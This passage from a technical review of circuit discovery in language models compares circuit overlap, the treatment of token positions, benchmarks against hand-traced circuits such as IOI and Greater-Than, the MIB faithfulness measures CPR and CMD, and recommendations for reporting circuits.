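Larger circuits overlap more by chance. If two random circuits each contain a share p of the graph's edges, their expected Jaccard overlap is about p ÷ (2 − p). The token-copying circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found contain on average 31% of the edges in their smallest Pythia model and 2.8% in their largest, so the expected overlaps are 0.18 and 0.014. The measured overlap between circuits for different token frequencies was 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. The largest model's overlap is lower, but it is about 26 times the chance level, compared with about four times in the smallest.

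The discovery method can affect a circuit more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits from EAP-IG with circuits from relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Comparing a position-specific circuit from one method with a position-agnostic circuit from another would therefore mix the effect of distinguishing positions with the effect of the method.

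High overlap doesn't establish that two circuits do the same thing, either. In the same study, ablating another task's EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Since the study's circuits don't distinguish token positions, an MLP block that processes a name in one task and a number in another counts as shared.

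A more direct test is to find a circuit on one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* applies this test to 136 pairs of prompt sets, where both sets in a pair belong to the same task:

| Result | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

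Overlap hardly distinguishes the first two groups. One of the tasks lists objects and the boxes that contain them, then asks what is in a particular box. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Its overlap with the circuit for the eighth object was 0.41. These circuits include each of their edges at every token position, so a change in the positions where the model uses the same connections could not cause the failure by itself. The first circuit must lack connections that the model needs for the other prompts, or contain connections that reduce faithfulness on them.

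### Recovering hand-made circuits

Researchers can also judge an automatic method by checking whether it finds a circuit already traced by hand. Conmy and colleagues treat this as a classification problem in which the method should select only the edges that belong to the hand-traced circuit. They vary the size of the selected circuit and plot the share of correct edges found against the share of other edges included by mistake. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

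The hand-made circuits in this test have no positions, so a method is not penalized for selecting the right connection at the wrong token. If P is the hand-made circuit, S contains 10 of P's 12 pairs, and 10 of S's 15 edges are correct. With positions, S contains 17 of P's 20 edges, but only 17 of S's 150 edges are correct. A method that located all 20 edges exactly would get no credit for finding their positions. The IOI and Docstring tests with and without positions also showed that the reference circuit behaves differently from the circuit its discoverers described.

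Turning a hand-drawn diagram into a list of edges requires further choices. The IOI diagram groups heads by function. Where an arrow links two groups, Conmy and colleagues connect every head in the first group to every head in the second. The arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name mover heads becomes 12 edges, although some of these may not matter. With the connections to and from MLP blocks, the circuit has 1,041 edges.

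For Greater-Than, the original diagram included all connections from earlier components to the queries of certain middle-layer heads. These would have made up more than half of the circuit's edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLP blocks, which left a circuit of 262 edges. In one run, ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. If the 262-edge version is the reference, every selected edge was correct, but the run found only about a quarter of the circuit.

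Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their reference circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and omit important ones, so an automatic method gets a lower score for finding a real connection that the original researchers missed. The ranking of methods also depends on the search metric. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence, ahead of the gradient-based method HISP at 0.789. When both used logit difference, ACDC scored 0.589 and HISP scored 0.836.

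Researchers still score methods against hand-made circuits without checking positions. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks parts of the model by the gradients they have in common across paraphrases of a prompt, and reports perfect precision for the IOI heads in its top-ten lists for GPT-2 small. Its precision measure gives full credit for a head wherever it acts, so it can't detect errors in position. If a hand-made circuit has reliable positions, a position-specific method should also be scored on them, and a faithfulness test is necessary in either case.

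### The conventions in current use

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses position-agnostic edges. Mueller and colleagues define an edge as the flow of information between two nodes, such as an attention head and an MLP block, without reference to token position. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry built on the benchmark's code, in which the search makes one yes-or-no decision about each edge.

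Entrants submit circuits of several sizes, or importance scores from which the organisers can build them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the evaluation then uses the area under the faithfulness curve. The benchmark has two versions of this measure. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, where lower is better.

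For IOI in GPT-2 small, Nikankin and colleagues report baseline scores of 2.49 on CPR and 0.031 on CMD. If circuit size runs from 0 to 1, a method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A CPR of 2.49 therefore comes from circuits that favour the right name much more strongly than the model does. The CMD baseline avoids this partly because it uses a different circuit, built by ranking edges by absolute score. The CPR baseline ranks edges by signed score, which puts harmful edges last.

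Neither measure allows a direct comparison between position-specific and position-agnostic circuits, because each kind's size is measured on a different scale. In GPT-2 small, circuit P has 0.006% of the within-position edges on a ten-token prompt. Without its positions, it has 0.037% of the position-agnostic edges, which is about six times as large a share. A researcher would have to drop P's positions to enter it under the benchmark's definition.

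Adding scores over positions might also make some edges' scores unstable. The total for edge A in the earlier example, with effects of 10 and −9, would change sign if the second effect became −11. Nikankin and colleagues scored the IOI edges in GPT-2 small on ten resamples of the data and found that 9.1% had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others. They did not check whether these edges had opposing effects at different positions.

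Most of the 2026 discovery papers considered here also leave positions out. The circuits in *Beyond Patching* consist of weight matrices, which are the same at every position. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) scores edges by comparing activations with the directions that distinguish the possible answers, but only at the final token, to keep the method simple.

| Work | Parts of the circuit | Treatment of positions |
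|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Edges between components | One decision for all positions |
| *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* | Edges between components | One score for all positions |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Heads and MLP blocks, or neurons | One score for all positions |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Beyond Patching* | Weight matrices | None |
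| Saurez and colleagues | Edges between components | Scores from the final position only |
| *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* | Edges between components | Separate scores, using PEAP |

Saurez and colleagues evaluate their circuits with CPR and CMD. If they followed the benchmark's definition of an edge, they used scores from one position to choose which edges to keep at every position in the test. This method could miss connections that matter earlier in the prompt, such as the one from head 4.11 to head 5.5 at "went" in the IOI circuit.

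### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Differences between two circuits may not reflect any difference in how the model works. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in their copying study. For each Pythia model, they ran ACDC three times on each of five conditions (the four frequency bands and the mixture), with new prompts each time, which produced 75 circuits in total.

Circuits from the same band had a slightly higher Jaccard overlap than circuits from different bands. The difference ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 across the five models and was statistically significant in each. In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens also tended to have more edges. A researcher who looked only at structure could conclude that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

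The functional tests suggested the opposite. The researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. In the smallest, the gains were 12 and 10 points. Of these condition-specific edges, 87–93% appeared in only one of the three searches. By contrast, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models.

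The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the prediction position with one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output changed to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the full circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens had 92% accuracy on common ones, while circuits for common tokens had 72% accuracy on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-token circuits being larger. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the circuits again transferred broadly, but the difference reversed in four of the five models.

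A negative result like this is convincing only if the method can detect real differences. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. The overlap between circuits for different rules was 0.21, compared with 0.79 between repeated searches for the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

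An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the edges common to all five conditions. Their most important result for comparing scores is that the source-level test gave a higher accuracy in every model. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest, where accuracy was about 12% under the edge-level test and about 97% under the source-level test. These figures are for the common edges alone, and the source-level test could inflate accuracy by a different amount for the 75 full circuits.

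The increase is large because selecting one edge can add hundreds of others. In the largest model, a head in layer 10 has 222 outgoing edges, one to each of the 17 components in each of the 13 later layers and one to the output. If the circuit includes one of these edges, the source-level test keeps all 222. A high source-level score can show that the circuit contains the right components, but not that the selected edges among them are enough.

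Dropping positions also adds edges that the discoverers did not select, but it lowered the IOI score and raised the Docstring score. The 85-point figure is therefore not an estimate of how much dropping positions changes a circuit's score.

The 75 circuits also don't show whether the model specialises by position. If a model used one connection at position 18 for rare tokens and at position 20 for common tokens, both position-agnostic circuits would include it at every position, so each could still transfer to the other band. Swapping the residual stream tests only the prediction position, and the position-specific attribution scores described earlier can't replace a transfer test. A direct test would be to search for position-specific circuits in each band and try them on the others. This would need no schema, because all the prompts have the same length and layout.

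### What to report

Other researchers can compare a circuit with their own if its discoverers publish the following:

1. The nodes and edges of the graph, including whether query, key and value inputs are separate, whether the count includes cross-position edges, and the total number of edges. A circuit's edge count means little without these details.

2. A complete, machine-readable list of edges, with a token position or span for each one, or a statement that it applies everywhere. Without the list, other researchers can't convert the circuit to another graph, and may have to guess where its edges act.

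3. The clean and corrupted prompts, the tokeniser and the role of each position. Other researchers need the roles to apply the circuit to new prompts, and need both versions of each prompt to see where resample ablation can have an effect.

4. Exactly what the test left intact. A test that also keeps unselected edges measures a larger circuit, whose score can be very different.

5. The replacement values, the metric, the averaging method and the scores for individual prompts. All of these can change the reported faithfulness, and an average can hide prompts on which the circuit fails.

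6. For a position-specific circuit, its score both with and without positions. The second score allows a comparison with position-agnostic circuits.

7. The search method, the rule for selecting edges and the results of at least three searches. Starting from the same attribution method, Nikankin and colleagues got CMD scores between 0.022 and 0.097 on IOI in GPT-2 small by changing how they filtered and selected edges. In the copying study, 27–79% of the edges appeared in only one or two of three searches on the same band.

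8. For any claim about overlap, the share of each circuit's edges found in the other, the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated searches. Jaccard overlap alone can't distinguish a small circuit contained in a large one from two circuits that use mostly different connections.
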